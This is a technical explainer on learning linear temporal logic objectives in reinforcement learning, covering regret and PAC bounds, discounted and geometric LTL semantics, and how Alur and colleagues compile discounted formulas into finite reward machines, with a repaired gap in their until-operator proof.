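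A user can stop training as soon as the bound on the average regret falls below some threshold. Regret over K episodes can never exceed K, because each episode adds at most 1, so a bound above K gives no information. For 12 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.1 and no episode longer than 100 steps, the bound stays above K until the robot has completed nearly a billion episodes. As with the PAC algorithm, the measured behaviour was much better than the bound. In a gridworld test, the method needed fewer episodes to converge than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues.

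Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free algorithm may produce bad policies forever. For example, an algorithm that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is perfect otherwise, will have failed 1,000 times after a million episodes. Its average regret is then 0.001 and still falling. A low average therefore describes the collection of policies the robot has used, and an engineer who deploys the most recent policy could pick one that fails.

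### Guessing the missing number

The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues does not need p_min as an input. In stage k, it uses 1/2ᵏ as the guessed lower bound on p_min, the tolerated error, and the tolerated risk.

Within a stage, the program simulates many runs and estimates a lower bound for each transition probability, which leaves some probability unassigned. It then computes a lower value for every state by treating the unassigned probability as certain failure, and an upper value by treating it as certain success, so the true chance of reaching the goal lies between the two. If the robot can circle between two states forever, each state's upper value depends on the other's, and both stay at 1 even when the goal is out of reach. The program therefore merges such states into one, but only after trying the actions inside the loop so often that it would almost certainly have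 seen any way out if the current guess for p_min is right.

The argument for convergence has three parts.

1. At some stage the guess drops below the true p_min. From then on the stage's assumption is correct, so with enough simulations its policy is within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
2. There are finitely many policies that take one fixed action in each state, so there is a definite gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best has to be optimal.
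3. The risks 1/2ᵏ add up to a finite number. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1. After the last failure, every policy is optimal.

Suppose the rarest transition in a building has probability 0.001. The long route succeeds with probability 1, and the second-best policy is a short route that succeeds with probability 0.999. Both conditions hold from stage 10, since 1/2¹⁰ is just under 0.001. The chance that stage 10 or any later stage returns the wrong route is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + …, or about 0.002.

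That calculation used two numbers that the learner doesn't have. At any stage, a rare enough exit will probably not have occurred yet, and the program may then merge the states around it into a dead end. A long series of identical policies doesn't rule this out. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap for designers who know a common denominator of each action's transition probabilities. But for 12 states, 4 actions and probabilities that are multiples of 1/5, the bound is only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴, and the tolerated error doesn't fall below it until stage 343.

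The guarantee is still stronger than earlier ones of its type, because the policies eventually become optimal. The translation to average reward ensures only that the policies' values approach the optimum.

### Nine benchmarks

The number of simulations that the proof calls for is astronomically large, so Palasamudram and colleagues replaced it in their program with one that grows quadratically with the stage. They also replaced the test for loops with a simpler rule of thumb. The theorem does not strictly cover this version. They ran it ten times on each of nine standard models, mostly of communication and coordination protocols, with a limit of 36 hours on a single processor core. Five of the nine show the range of results:

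| Model | States | Share of states seen | Best probability | Stage at which the policy settled | Samples until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 46% | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

The median over all nine was stage 2, and the learned policies came within 0.01 of the best probability. Model size did not predict difficulty well, since the largest model needed less than a thousandth as many samples as CSMA 2-2. One of the remaining four results means little, because the best probability in that model is 0 to two decimal places and almost any policy achieves it.

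Palasamudram and colleagues could recognise the optimal policies because they knew the correct answers for these models. Without those answers, a user would have had to train for many more stages before the program produced evidence that the policy was good. For the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about sharing resources, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper values only began to converge around stage 16.

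### What the theorem leaves open

LTL tasks are not hard in every environment. If p is 0.1 in the two-action example, a learner has a 96% chance of seeing an informative transition within 30 steps. The theorem shows that no single number of steps is enough for every environment, and its proof relies on environments where the outcome depends on one very rare event. Whether an office is such an environment depends on the particular office.

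Sometimes the designer knows the missing parameter. The rules of a dice game fix its smallest probability, and whoever wrote a simulator can often find it in the code. For a physical building, the designer has to guess, although records of wear and maintenance may support the guess.

An engineer can also test the trained policy on tasks with a time limit. If the robot makes 3,000 deliveries without breaking anything, the engineer can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below one in 1,000 deliveries. That may be enough if the robot will make only 100 deliveries in its working life. But the test result is no evidence for G ¬d, which rules out any fixed accident rate above zero.

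## Giving the formula itself a discounted meaning

G ¬d is not PAC-MDP learnable because a single breakage, however late, makes it false. In discounted LTL, events late in a trace can change the trace's score only slightly. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected score.

### Where the idea came from

Discounted temporal logic began in verification, the field that uses mathematical proof to check whether a system meets its specification. In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) argued that in a system that never stops, a possible bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. They also wanted the values of a system's properties to be robust, changing only slightly when the system changes slightly.

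Reachability and safety properties are easy to discount. In *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* (2003), de Alfaro gives a trace that reaches its target after k steps the value αᵏ, and a trace that stays safe for k steps the value 1 − αᵏ, where α is the discount factor. There are many ways to discount a property like GF charger, such as by the time until the first visit, the number of visits, or the time until the second visit. De Alfaro attaches the discount factor to the "one step later" operator of the μ-calculus, a logic that defines properties by recursive equations. For example, the value of reaching the office is 1 in the office and otherwise α times its value one step later.

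In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) added discounting to the more familiar notation of LTL. An engineer can discount an "until" with any function that strictly decreases towards 0, such as λⁱ or 1/(i + 1), and can still use the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones. An earlier discounted LTL, by Mandrali, added up values along the trace, whereas Almagor and colleagues take the largest or smallest value. They consider systems without probabilities and score each one by its worst trace.

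Alur and colleagues applied this logic to MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. They allow only exponential discounting, require a discount factor below 1 on every temporal operator, including "next", and score a policy by its average value over traces instead of its value on the worst trace.

### Operators that expire at random

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) proposed a different logic for reinforcement learning, called geometric LTL. One of their examples shows the problem they wanted to avoid. A robot can take a route that always passes through one bad state before the goal, or a route that avoids bad states unless the robot slips, with probability p, into one it can never leave. The task is to reach the goal without touching a bad state, so the second route is better for every p below 1. Suppose the robot gets a reward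 of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 gives the second route the higher expected return, but if p is 0.3, no penalty does, because a trapped robot is penalized at every step.

In geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a timer that keeps running at each step with probability λ. F o succeeds if the robot reaches the office before the timer runs out, and G ¬d succeeds if the timer runs out before anything breaks. If the relevant event first happens at step n, F o succeeds with probability λⁿ and G ¬d with probability 1 − λⁿ, the values de Alfaro assigns. Yang and colleagues classify geometric LTL as an "LTL-like objective" because its semantics differ from those of LTL.

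For a conjunction, the timers run independently, so the probabilities of the conjuncts multiply. If the robot delivers at step 20 and breaks something at step 100, then with λ = 0.99 the two conjuncts have probabilities 0.82 and 0.63, and the conjunction has probability 0.52. The logic of Almagor and colleagues instead takes the smaller value, 0.63.

Alur and colleagues object that geometric LTL has no clear semantics for nested operators. They give no example, but GF charger shows the problem. The construction of Littman and colleagues tracks only one required visit to the charger at a time and starts a new requirement after each visit, rather than adding one at every step. The formula fails if the inner timer runs out before the robot reaches the charger, but succeeds if the outer timer runs out while the robot is still looking for the charger.

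With λ = 0.99 for both timers, a robot that never charges succeeds with probability 0.497, and one that charges at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on succeeds with probability 0.52. The timers are memoryless, so many short waits are nearly as dangerous as one endless wait. The construction assigns a definite number to every formula, but here that number barely reflects whether the robot keeps charging. In discounted LTL, the robot that never charges scores 0 and the other scores 0.904.

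### The semantics

Let ρ be a trace and ρᵢ the part of it from step i onwards, so ρ₀ is the whole trace. Five rules define ⟦φ, ρ⟧, the score of φ on ρ.

| Formula | Score on ρ |
|---|---|
| p | 1 if the first label contains p, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 − ⟦φ, ρ⟧ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ⟦φ, ρ⟧ and ⟦ψ, ρ⟧ |
| X_λ φ | λ · ⟦φ, ρ₁⟧ |
| φ U_λ ψ | the largest value, over all i ≥ 0, of min(λⁱ⟦ψ, ρᵢ⟧, λʲ⟦φ, ρⱼ⟧ for every j < i) |

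Strictly, the last rule needs a supremum, because the values along an infinite trace may approach a bound without reaching it. The other operators are abbreviations, as in ordinary LTL. Conjunction is ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), so its score is the smaller of the two scores. F_λ φ is true U_λ φ, so its score is the largest of the values λⁱ⟦φ, ρᵢ⟧. G_λ φ is ¬F_λ ¬φ. If every λ were 1, the rules would reduce to ordinary LTL, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

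Under these rules, if a single proposition p first holds at step n, F_λ p has the usual score of λⁿ. G_λ p scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails. With λ = 0.99, G_λ ¬d scores 0.182 if the first breakage is at step 20, and about 0.5 if it is at step 69.

The coffee task becomes F_λ(c ∧ F_λ o) ∧ G_λ ¬d. If the robot fetches coffee at step 5 and delivers it at step 20, the inner F_λ o scores λ¹⁵ at step 5. The outer operator multiplies this by λ⁵, so the first half scores λ²⁰, or 0.818. If nothing ever breaks, the second half scores 1, and the formula gets the smaller of the two scores, 0.818.

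If the robot delivers at step 20 and breaks something at step 50, the second half drops to 0.395 and so does the score. If it first breaks something at step 170 or later, the second half stays above 0.818, so the score doesn't change.

The minimum also produces odd compromises when two goals conflict. If the robot cannot enter the office without breaking something in the doorway, it cannot satisfy the plain formula F o ∧ G ¬d. The discounted version gives a score of min(λⁿ, 1 − λⁿ) for entering at step n, which is largest when the two values are closest. At λ = 0.99, the best policy is to wait outside until step 69, then enter and break the object, for a score of about 0.5.

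### Blocks and gaps

With discounts, we can read the score of F G up from the blocks of time during which the pendulum is up. A block that starts at step n and lasts m steps is worth

λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ),

where λ₁ belongs to F and λ₂ to G. The score is the value of the best block. A lower λ₁ puts more weight on starting early, and λ₂ determines how much a longer block adds.

Suppose both discount factors are 0.99. A pendulum that swings up at step 100 and stays up forever scores 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. One that swings up at step 10, stays up for 100 steps and then falls for good scores 0.904 × 0.634, or 0.573. The second scores higher even though only the first satisfies F G up.

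GF charger is scored the same way, using gaps. A gap without a visit that starts at step n and lasts m steps has a penalty of λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), and the score is 1 minus the largest penalty. For the robot that charges every ten steps, the first gap has the largest penalty, 0.096. If that robot stopped charging forever after step 500, the endless gap would have a penalty of only about 0.007, so the score would still be 0.904.

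### How discounting makes learning possible

If every factor in a formula is at most λ, two traces that agree on their first T labels have scores that differ by at most λᵀ. This is because anything from step T onward affects the score only after at least T multiplications by λ, or through an operator whose value is already capped at λᵀ. The other operations (maximum, minimum and subtraction from 1) cannot increase a difference.

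To know the score to within ε, it is therefore enough to observe

T ≥ log ε / log λ

steps. For ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, that is 459 steps.

Discounting also removes the sensitivity to rare transitions. Suppose one action never breaks anything, and another breaks something with probability q at each step. Always taking the first action satisfies G ¬d with probability 1, and always taking the second with probability 0, however small q is. Under G_λ ¬d, the expected score of the second policy is

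(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λq).

At λ = 0.99 and q = 0.0001, this is 0.990. A user who tolerates an error of 0.01 can accept either action, so it doesn't matter if the learner has never seen the second one fail.

Alur and colleagues turn this into a PAC algorithm for every discounted LTL formula, including those with several different factors.

1. Compute T from ε and the largest factor in the formula.
2. Unroll the environment for T steps. A state of the unrolled MDP consists of an environment state and the complete list of labels so far, and each move adds one label to the list.
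3. Give no reward until step T. Then compute the formula's score on the recorded labels, counting everything after the end as 0, and pay this score as the reward.
4. Run an existing PAC algorithm for tasks with a fixed time limit.

The reward in the unrolled MDP is Markovian because the state contains everything the score depends on. If the PAC algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best for the truncated task, that policy is within 3ε of the best on the original task, since truncation may overstate its value by ε and understate the best policy's value by ε. (Alur and colleagues state 2ε, but the difference doesn't affect the theorem, because one can start with a smaller ε.) None of these steps requires knowing the transition probabilities.

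The difficulty is the number of label lists. Three propositions give eight possible labels, so there are 8⁴⁵⁹, or about 3 × 10⁴¹⁴, lists of length 459. Halving ε adds 69 steps and multiplies this number by about 10⁶². For a fixed formula, the growth is still polynomial in 1/ε, but with a degree of about 207.

The robot does not need to take that many steps. The label history does not affect how the environment changes, so a learner can pool its observations across histories, as CRM does across machine states. However, it would still have to compute and store a policy that may depend on the whole label history. The algorithm shows that learning is possible in principle, but running it requires a much more compact record of the past.

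Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove a more general theorem in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. Their construction is much the same and uses histories of states and actions. They require the objective to be uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for H steps have scores within ε of each other. G ¬d does not meet this condition, because every safe beginning can lead to a score of 1 or 0. Geometric LTL meets it, as do discounted reward machines and the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with its two discount factors held fixed. If a program can compute the score to any precision, a program can also compute H. The condition is sufficient for learnability but not necessary, although Yang and colleagues know of no objective in earlier work that is learnable without meeting it.

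### A late failure costs almost nothing

A learner can ignore everything after step 459, including breakages, only because those steps hardly affect the score. We can compare three policies under G ¬d and G_λ ¬d.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Score, λ = 0.99 | Score, λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks something at once in 1% of runs, otherwise never | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Certain to break something at step 500 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.394 |
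| Certain to break something at step 5,000 | 0 | more than 0.999 | 0.993 |

With λ = 0.99, both policies that are certain to violate the safety rule score higher than the one that nearly always obeys it, so a learner that works perfectly would prefer them. Raising λ to 0.999 corrects the ranking for the policy that violates the rule at step 500, but not for the one that violates it at step 5,000.

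A breakage that is sure to happen at step n scores better than the 1% risk when λⁿ is below 0.01. At λ = 0.99 this holds from step 459 on, the same threshold as before, because the inequality is the same. The designer cannot shorten the learner's horizon without also making later failures count for less.

Discounting the formula doesn't change the choice between the two routes to the office either. F_λ o gives an arrival the same score as a learner with γ = λ does, so at λ = 0.99 the short route still scores higher. Combining it with G_λ ¬d by taking the minimum doesn't help, because a run that fails already scores close to 0. But the preference for speed is now explicit in the specification, so readers can see it and object to it.

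The formula F_λ o ∧ G ¬d discounts only the delivery and leaves the safety rule undiscounted. Almagor and colleagues allow this, and a breakage at any step then brings the score to 0. But a logic with undiscounted operators contains all of LTL, including the formulas that no PAC algorithm can learn, so Alur and colleagues exclude such operators.

### When it is worth postponing a failure

De Alfaro defends discounted safety because ordinary safety does not distinguish a late failure from an early one. A system violates G ¬d even if it first fails long after it was expected to be replaced. In *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014) similarly interpret the discounted operator to mean that a violation in the far future does only a little harm.

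The argument is strongest when failure is certain in the long run. Suppose that even the most careful robot breaks something with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, and a careless one with probability 1 in 100. Both satisfy G ¬d with probability 0, so satisfaction probability gives no reason to prefer the careful robot. With λ = 0.99, their discounted scores are 0.990 and 0.503. Alur and colleagues count it as an advantage of discounted LTL that a policy that cannot satisfy the formula can still score higher by delaying the failure.

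How useful the score is depends on λ. If the owner retires the robot with probability 1 − λ at each step, then 1 − λⁿ is the chance that the robot is out of service before a breakage due at step n. With λ = 0.99, the robot works for 100 steps on average, so it would rarely last until a breakage at step 500, and the ranking in the table would be reasonable. For a robot that works for 100,000 steps on average, λ should be 0.99999, and the learner would have to look about 460,000 steps ahead for ε = 0.01. Using λ = 0.99 for that robot to speed up training would change the task.

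This interpretation applies to a single F_λ or G_λ, but not to a conjunction, where taking the minimum can mean that a late breakage doesn't lower the value. It also doesn't justify discounting a breakage that would hurt somebody. In that case the designer would probably also want to know the satisfaction probability, at least over the robot's working life.

### What a program can decide

Almagor and colleagues proved that checking discounted formulas exactly is decidable. Given a system without probabilities, a formula and a threshold v, a program can determine whether every trace scores at least v. The proof had to avoid a direct translation, which would produce an automaton with infinitely many states because a discounted formula can take infinitely many values. With exponential discounting, the problem is in PSPACE, the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL, so the memory needed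 grows only polynomially with the size of the formula and threshold.

Their method tracks what the trace still has to achieve. For example, if F_λ o must score more than 0.8, with λ = 0.99, then after one step without reaching the office, the rest of the trace must score more than 0.8/0.99, or about 0.808. This threshold rises with each further step and exceeds 1 after 23 steps, when the trace has failed. The automaton therefore needs only a limited number of waiting states. A threshold of 0 never rises, so it sets no such limit, but checking whether a score can be positive reduces to a question in ordinary LTL.

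Almagor and colleagues proved that the problem becomes undecidable once the logic can take averages, even with a single discounting function. A designer might naturally want to average two scores to trade speed against safety without the odd effects of the minimum. The problem is still decidable if the logic can multiply a score by a constant.

The proof uses averages to compare numbers of any size. Consider a trace with i steps labelled a, followed by j steps labelled b. Discounted formulas can produce the scores λⁱ and λʲ, and negation gives 1 − λⁱ and 1 − λʲ. Average λⁱ with 1 − λʲ, and λʲ with 1 − λⁱ, then take the smaller result:

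1/2 − |λⁱ − λʲ| / 2.

This is exactly 1/2 if i = j and less otherwise. A formula can therefore test whether a trace is a correct record of a run of a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory consists of two whole numbers. If a program could always decide whether some trace scores at least 1/2 on a given formula, it could also decide whether any given two-counter machine eventually halts, which is impossible.

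The proof depends on exact comparisons. With λ = 0.99, changing a count from 500 to 501 changes the score by only about 0.00003. Nakagawa and Hasuo showed that, even with averaging, a program can still find a trace whose score is within any chosen margin of the best, because the margin lets it ignore the far future. They ask for a near-optimal trace partly because an optimal one may not exist. Averaging does not enlarge differences between scores, so the truncation-based PAC algorithm would also work with it.

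Finding the best policy in an MDP is a separate problem, because the score is then an average over random traces. In 2023, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a program can compute an optimal policy for discounted LTL in general, even given all the transition probabilities. They solved the case of uniform discounting by compiling the formula into a reward machine.

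## Building a finite reward machine from a discounted formula

The PAC algorithm for discounted LTL stores the complete list of labels seen so far, and at λ = 0.99 there can be about 10⁴¹⁴ such lists. Alur and colleagues prove that a finite reward machine can replace the list under uniform discounting, where every temporal operator in the formula has the same λ. When the learner's γ is set to λ, the machine's return equals the formula's score on every trace.

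The task then becomes an ordinary discounted-reward problem in the product MDP, so it has an optimal finite-memory policy. If the transition probabilities are known, policy iteration or linear programming finds one. If they aren't, any learning algorithm for discounted reward can be used, including those with PAC guarantees.

The theorem adds little for the simplest formulas, such as F_λ o, whose score already equals the return from a reward of 1 for reaching o. *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains one policy to follow many LTL formulas, points out this match and leaves extending it to other formulas for later work. The difficulty begins with "or", because the score of φ ∨ ψ is the larger of two scores, but a reward machine can only add up rewards as the labels arrive, before it is known which score will be larger.

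### Propositions, negation and next

The construction starts with a small machine for each proposition and combines these machines according to the structure of the formula, working from the inside outwards.

The value of a proposition p depends only on the first label. If that label contains p, the machine outputs a reward of 1 − λ at every step from then on. Otherwise it always outputs 0. Since (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1, the discounted total is 1 or 0, as required. A single reward of 1 at the first step would give the same total, but spreading it out keeps every reward small, which the later steps of the construction need.

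The machine for ¬φ is the machine for φ with every reward c replaced by 1 − λ − c. Rewards of 1 − λ at every step have a discounted total of 1, so the new total is 1 minus the old one.

The machine for X_λ φ is the machine for φ with a new start state added. From this state, any first label gives reward 0 and leads to the original start state. The machine for φ therefore runs one step late, so its total reward is multiplied by λ.

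All these machines share three properties, and every later step of the construction has to preserve them:

- The discounted rewards add up to the formula's score.
- Every reward lies between 0 and 1 − λ. From step n onwards, a machine can therefore add at most λⁿ to its total.
- Inside a strongly connected component, a group of states that can all be reached from one another, every transition pays the same reward, which is either 0 or 1 − λ.

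### The larger of two scores

For φ₁ ∨ φ₂, the new machine runs the machines for φ₁ and φ₂ in parallel and outputs rewards so that its running total always equals the larger of their two running totals. To do this, it has to store the difference between those two totals.

If R₁ and R₂ are the discounted totals after n steps, the gap is

ζ = (R₁ − R₂) / λⁿ.

Dividing by λⁿ expresses the difference in units of reward at the current step. A difference of 0.1 is small at the start, when each machine can still accumulate up to 1 in discounted reward. At λ = 0.99, it can no longer be made up after step 230, because the remaining discounted reward totals less than 0.1.

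When the two machines pay r₁ and r₂ on the next label, the gap becomes

ζ′ = (ζ + r₁ − r₂) / λ.

At each step, the combined machine outputs the increase in the larger total as its reward. If φ₁'s total is at least as large as φ₂'s after the step, meaning that ζ + r₁ − r₂ ≥ 0, the reward is r₁ + min(0, ζ). Otherwise it is r₂ − max(0, ζ). Usually this is just the reward from the formula with the larger total. When one formula overtakes the other, the machine subtracts the amount by which that formula was behind before the step.

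Once the gap reaches 1 in size, the trailing machine can no longer overtake the leading one, because it is at least λⁿ behind and can add at most λⁿ to its total from then on. The combined machine then drops the trailing machine and continues with the leading one alone.

### The example p ∨ X q at λ = 2/3

With λ = 2/3, the reward 1 − λ is 1/3. Let r₁ be the reward from the machine for p and r₂ the reward from the machine for X_λ q. The formula scores 1 if p is true at the start, 2/3 if p is false at the start and q is true at the next step, and 0 otherwise.

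| What is known so far | Gap | Label | r₁ | r₂ | Reward paid | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | contains p | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| nothing | 0 | no p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p true | 1/2 | contains q | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| p true | 1/2 | no q | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/4, race over |
| p true, q true | 3/4 | any | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 9/8, race over |
| p false | 0 | contains q | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
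| p false | 0 | no q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p false, q true | −1/2 | any | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −5/4, race over |
| p false, q false | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is true at the start, the machine gives a reward of 1/3 at every step, for a discounted total of 1. If p is false and q follows, it gives 0 once and then 1/3 forever, for a total of 2/3. If neither happens, it gives no reward.

In the third row, the gap grows from 1/2 to 3/4 even though both machines give the same reward. The difference between their totals hasn't changed, but there is less reward left to offset it.

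The construction produces 11 states, including those that follow the end of a race, but four are enough. Every state reached after p, or after "no p" and then q, gives a reward of 1/3 forever, so these can be merged into one. The other three are the start state, the state after a first label without p, and the state after "no p" and then "no q".

The same subformula leads throughout this example. The lead can change in ¬X a ∨ X b, which reads "if a is true at the next step, so is b". Suppose a and b are both true at step 1. With λ = 2/3, the left half earns first but scores only 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so the right half overtakes it with a score of 2/3.

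| Step | r₁ | r₂ | Reward paid | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 | −1/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −11/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −49/32, race over |

At step 1 the right half's total starts to rise but stays below the left half's, so the combined machine outputs 0. At step 2 the right half's total becomes the larger one. Closing the gap takes 1/4 out of the right half's reward of 1/3, so the combined machine outputs the remaining 1/12. From step 3 on, it outputs the full 1/3 at each step. The discounted total is 1/3 + 1/27 + 8/27 = 2/3, which is the correct score.

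Conjunction needs no separate construction because it is defined using negation and "or". The resulting machine follows the smaller of the two conjuncts' totals and drops the conjunct with the larger total once the difference reaches 1.

### Why there are only finitely many gaps

The gap is a real number that the machine divides by λ at every step, so finitely many states may not be enough, and for rewards in general they aren't. Boker and Henzinger had already used such gaps in *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (2014), for automata that score a sequence by the smallest discounted total among several runs. Boker and Henzinger divide by a factor above 1, whereas discounted LTL multiplies by λ, so their factor of 3/2 corresponds to λ = 2/3. They proved that the number of gaps is always finite when the factor is a whole number, but that for every other rational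 factor, some automata have infinitely many.

The machine for p ∨ X q is still finite at 2/3 because of the third property. Suppose the machines for φ₁ and φ₂ are each inside a strongly connected component and stay there for a while. Each then gives a constant reward of either 0 or 1 − λ, so there are three cases.

1. Both pay the same. Then ζ′ = ζ/λ. A gap of zero stays at zero, and any other gap grows by a factor of 1/λ per step until its size reaches 1.
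2. The machine for φ₁ pays 1 − λ and the one for φ₂ pays 0. The update rule then simplifies to 1 + ζ′ = (1 + ζ)/λ. Since ζ is above −1, the quantity 1 + ζ is positive and grows by a factor of 1/λ per step. It reaches 2 after a bounded number of steps, at which point the gap is 1.
3. The machine for φ₂ pays 1 − λ and the one for φ₁ pays 0. In the same way, 1 − ζ grows until it reaches 2 and the gap is −1.

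In the last two cases the gap can shrink at first, as it did when the right half of ¬X a ∨ X b caught up. But it always moves in the same direction, so it cannot return to an earlier value.

So if the two machines enter a pair of components with a given gap, only finitely many gaps can follow before they leave the pair or the race ends. A machine can't return to a component it has left, because the states it visited in between would then belong to that component. A run can therefore pass through only finitely many pairs. The gap starts at zero, and each pair turns finitely many possible gaps on entry into finitely many on exit. Since only finitely many transitions leave each pair, the total number of gaps is finite by induction over the pairs.

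Alur and colleagues also have to show that the new machine keeps the three properties, because the next operator in the formula can only use a machine that has them. The rewards stay between 0 and 1 − λ because the larger of the two totals never falls, and never rises in one step by more than the larger of the two machines' rewards. The rewards are also constant around any cycle. A cycle has to return to the same gap, and while both machines are still running, the three cases allow this only if the gap is zero and both machines give the same reward. The combined machine then gives that reward all the way round the cycle. After a race is over, it copies one machine, which already has this property.

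### Eventually

F_λ φ is an "or" without an end:

φ ∨ X_λ φ ∨ X_λ² φ ∨ X_λ³ φ ∨ …

The score of X_λ² φ comes from starting the machine for φ two steps late, and other delays work the same way. The machine for F_λ φ therefore starts a new copy of φ's machine at every step and tracks the best total among the copies. Its state contains each copy's current state and that copy's gap to the best total, which is zero or negative. It drops any copy whose gap falls to −1 or below.

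Another number, v, measures how far behind the leader a new copy would start. A new copy has earned nothing, so v is minus the leader's total divided by λⁿ. Once v reaches −1, a new copy could never catch up, so the machine stops creating them.

The pendulum formula F_λ G_λ up shows why the copies are needed. The machine for G_λ up gives a reward of 1 − λ at each step until the pendulum first falls, and 0 from then on. Suppose λ = 2/3 and the pendulum is up at step 0, down at step 1, and up from step 2 onwards. The first upright period has value 1 − λ = 1/3, and the second has value λ² = 4/9.

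The copy from step 0 earns 1/3 and then nothing. The copy from step 2 starts with a gap of −3/4 and earns 1/3 at every step, so its gap shrinks to −5/8, then −7/16, then −5/32. At step 5 it overtakes the first copy, and the machine outputs the surplus, 17/96. From step 6 the machine outputs the full 1/3. The discounted rewards add up to 1/3 + (2/3)⁵ · 17/96 + (2/3)⁶ = 4/9, the value of the better block.

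The finiteness proof divides a run into three phases.

- Before any copy has earned anything, v and all the gaps are zero. The copies can differ only in their states, so there are finitely many combinations.
- After the first payment v is negative, and it grows in size by a factor of at least 1/λ per step. It reaches −1 after a bounded number of steps, and the machine starts one copy at each of them.
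- From then on there are no new copies. The race has finitely many runners, who can only drop out, and the argument about constant rewards applies to each pair of them.

For F_λ p with λ = 2/3, these rules give six states. The worked figure in the full version of the paper lists the last state with a failed copy, evidently a misprint, since the machine would then stop giving rewards. Merging equivalent states leaves two, one that gives a reward of 0 until p is true and one that gives a reward of 1/3 forever.

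### Until, and a gap in the proof

φ₁ U_λ φ₂ is an endless "or" in which every option contains an "and":

φ₂ ∨ (X_λ φ₂ ∧ φ₁) ∨ (X_λ² φ₂ ∧ φ₁ ∧ X_λ φ₁) ∨ …

For example, the option with X_λ² φ₂ covers the case where φ₂ holds at step 2 after φ₁ has held at steps 0 and 1. Its total is the minimum of its parts' totals, and the whole formula's total is the maximum of the options' totals.

The machine therefore stores a set of options, each a set of copies with their gaps. It measures every gap against the total of the whole formula. It also keeps a separate set I of the copies of φ₁'s machine started so far, because every new option needs them. If a copy's gap reaches 1, the machine drops that copy, because its total is too large to be the smallest in any option that could still be the best. It drops an entire option if that option is too far behind to become the best.

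Alur and colleagues only sketch the proof of finiteness for this operator. It begins like the proof for F_λ, with the claim that all stored gaps are zero while v is zero, meaning the formula has earned nothing. Their own rules contradict this claim. One counterexample is p U_λ q with λ = 2/3 and first label {p}.

1. The only option so far is q itself. The label doesn't contain q, so the formula earns 0 and v stays at 0.
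2. The machine starts a copy for p. That copy reads the label {p} and earns 1/3.
3. Its gap to the formula's total is (1/3 − 0)/(2/3) = 1/2, which is below 1, so the machine stores it.

The state now has v = 0 and a stored gap of 1/2, both in I and in the new option that waits for q at the next step. The claim fails because the formula earns nothing until q arrives, even though p is already earning. This cannot happen in F_λ φ, because its total is the largest among the copies, so if that total is zero, every copy has earned zero.

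The conference version by Alur and colleagues makes the same claim in the same words. The full version adds a lemma showing that the stored numbers have the intended values, but omits the remaining details for the until operator, saying that they resemble those for F_λ.

The theorem survives, because the argument is easy to repair. While the formula has earned nothing, a stored copy that earns r has its gap updated to

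ζ′ = (ζ + r)/λ,

and r is never negative. A gap of zero stays at zero until the copy earns something. A positive gap grows by a factor of at least 1/λ per step, and the machine drops the copy when the gap reaches 1. In the example, the gap of 1/2 becomes (1/2 + 1/3)/(2/3) = 5/4 at the next step and the copy disappears.

If c is the smallest positive reward in the machines for φ₁ and φ₂, a positive gap starts at c/λ or more, so it can last only a bounded number of steps. At each of those steps, r has finitely many possible values. There are therefore finitely many possible positive gaps, and finitely many possible sets of copies and sets of options built from them.

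After the formula's first reward, v reaches −1 within a bounded number of steps, as it does for F_λ, and the machine stops adding options. The total of the whole formula always equals the total of some single copy, because taking maxima and minima of several numbers always returns one of them. Each stored gap is therefore a gap between two copies, and the argument about pairs applies again. So the mistake is a missing case in a proof sketch, and the result still holds.

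The printed rule for starting new copies of φ₁ also seems to contain a slip. It gives a new copy the value of v from after the current step, although the copy has yet to read the current label. In the example above, both values of v are zero, so the result is the same. But if the first label is {p, q}, the copy for p and the formula have both accumulated 1/3, so the gap should be 0, whereas the printed rule gives −3/4. Using the value of v from before the step gives the gap that the lemma in the full version requires.

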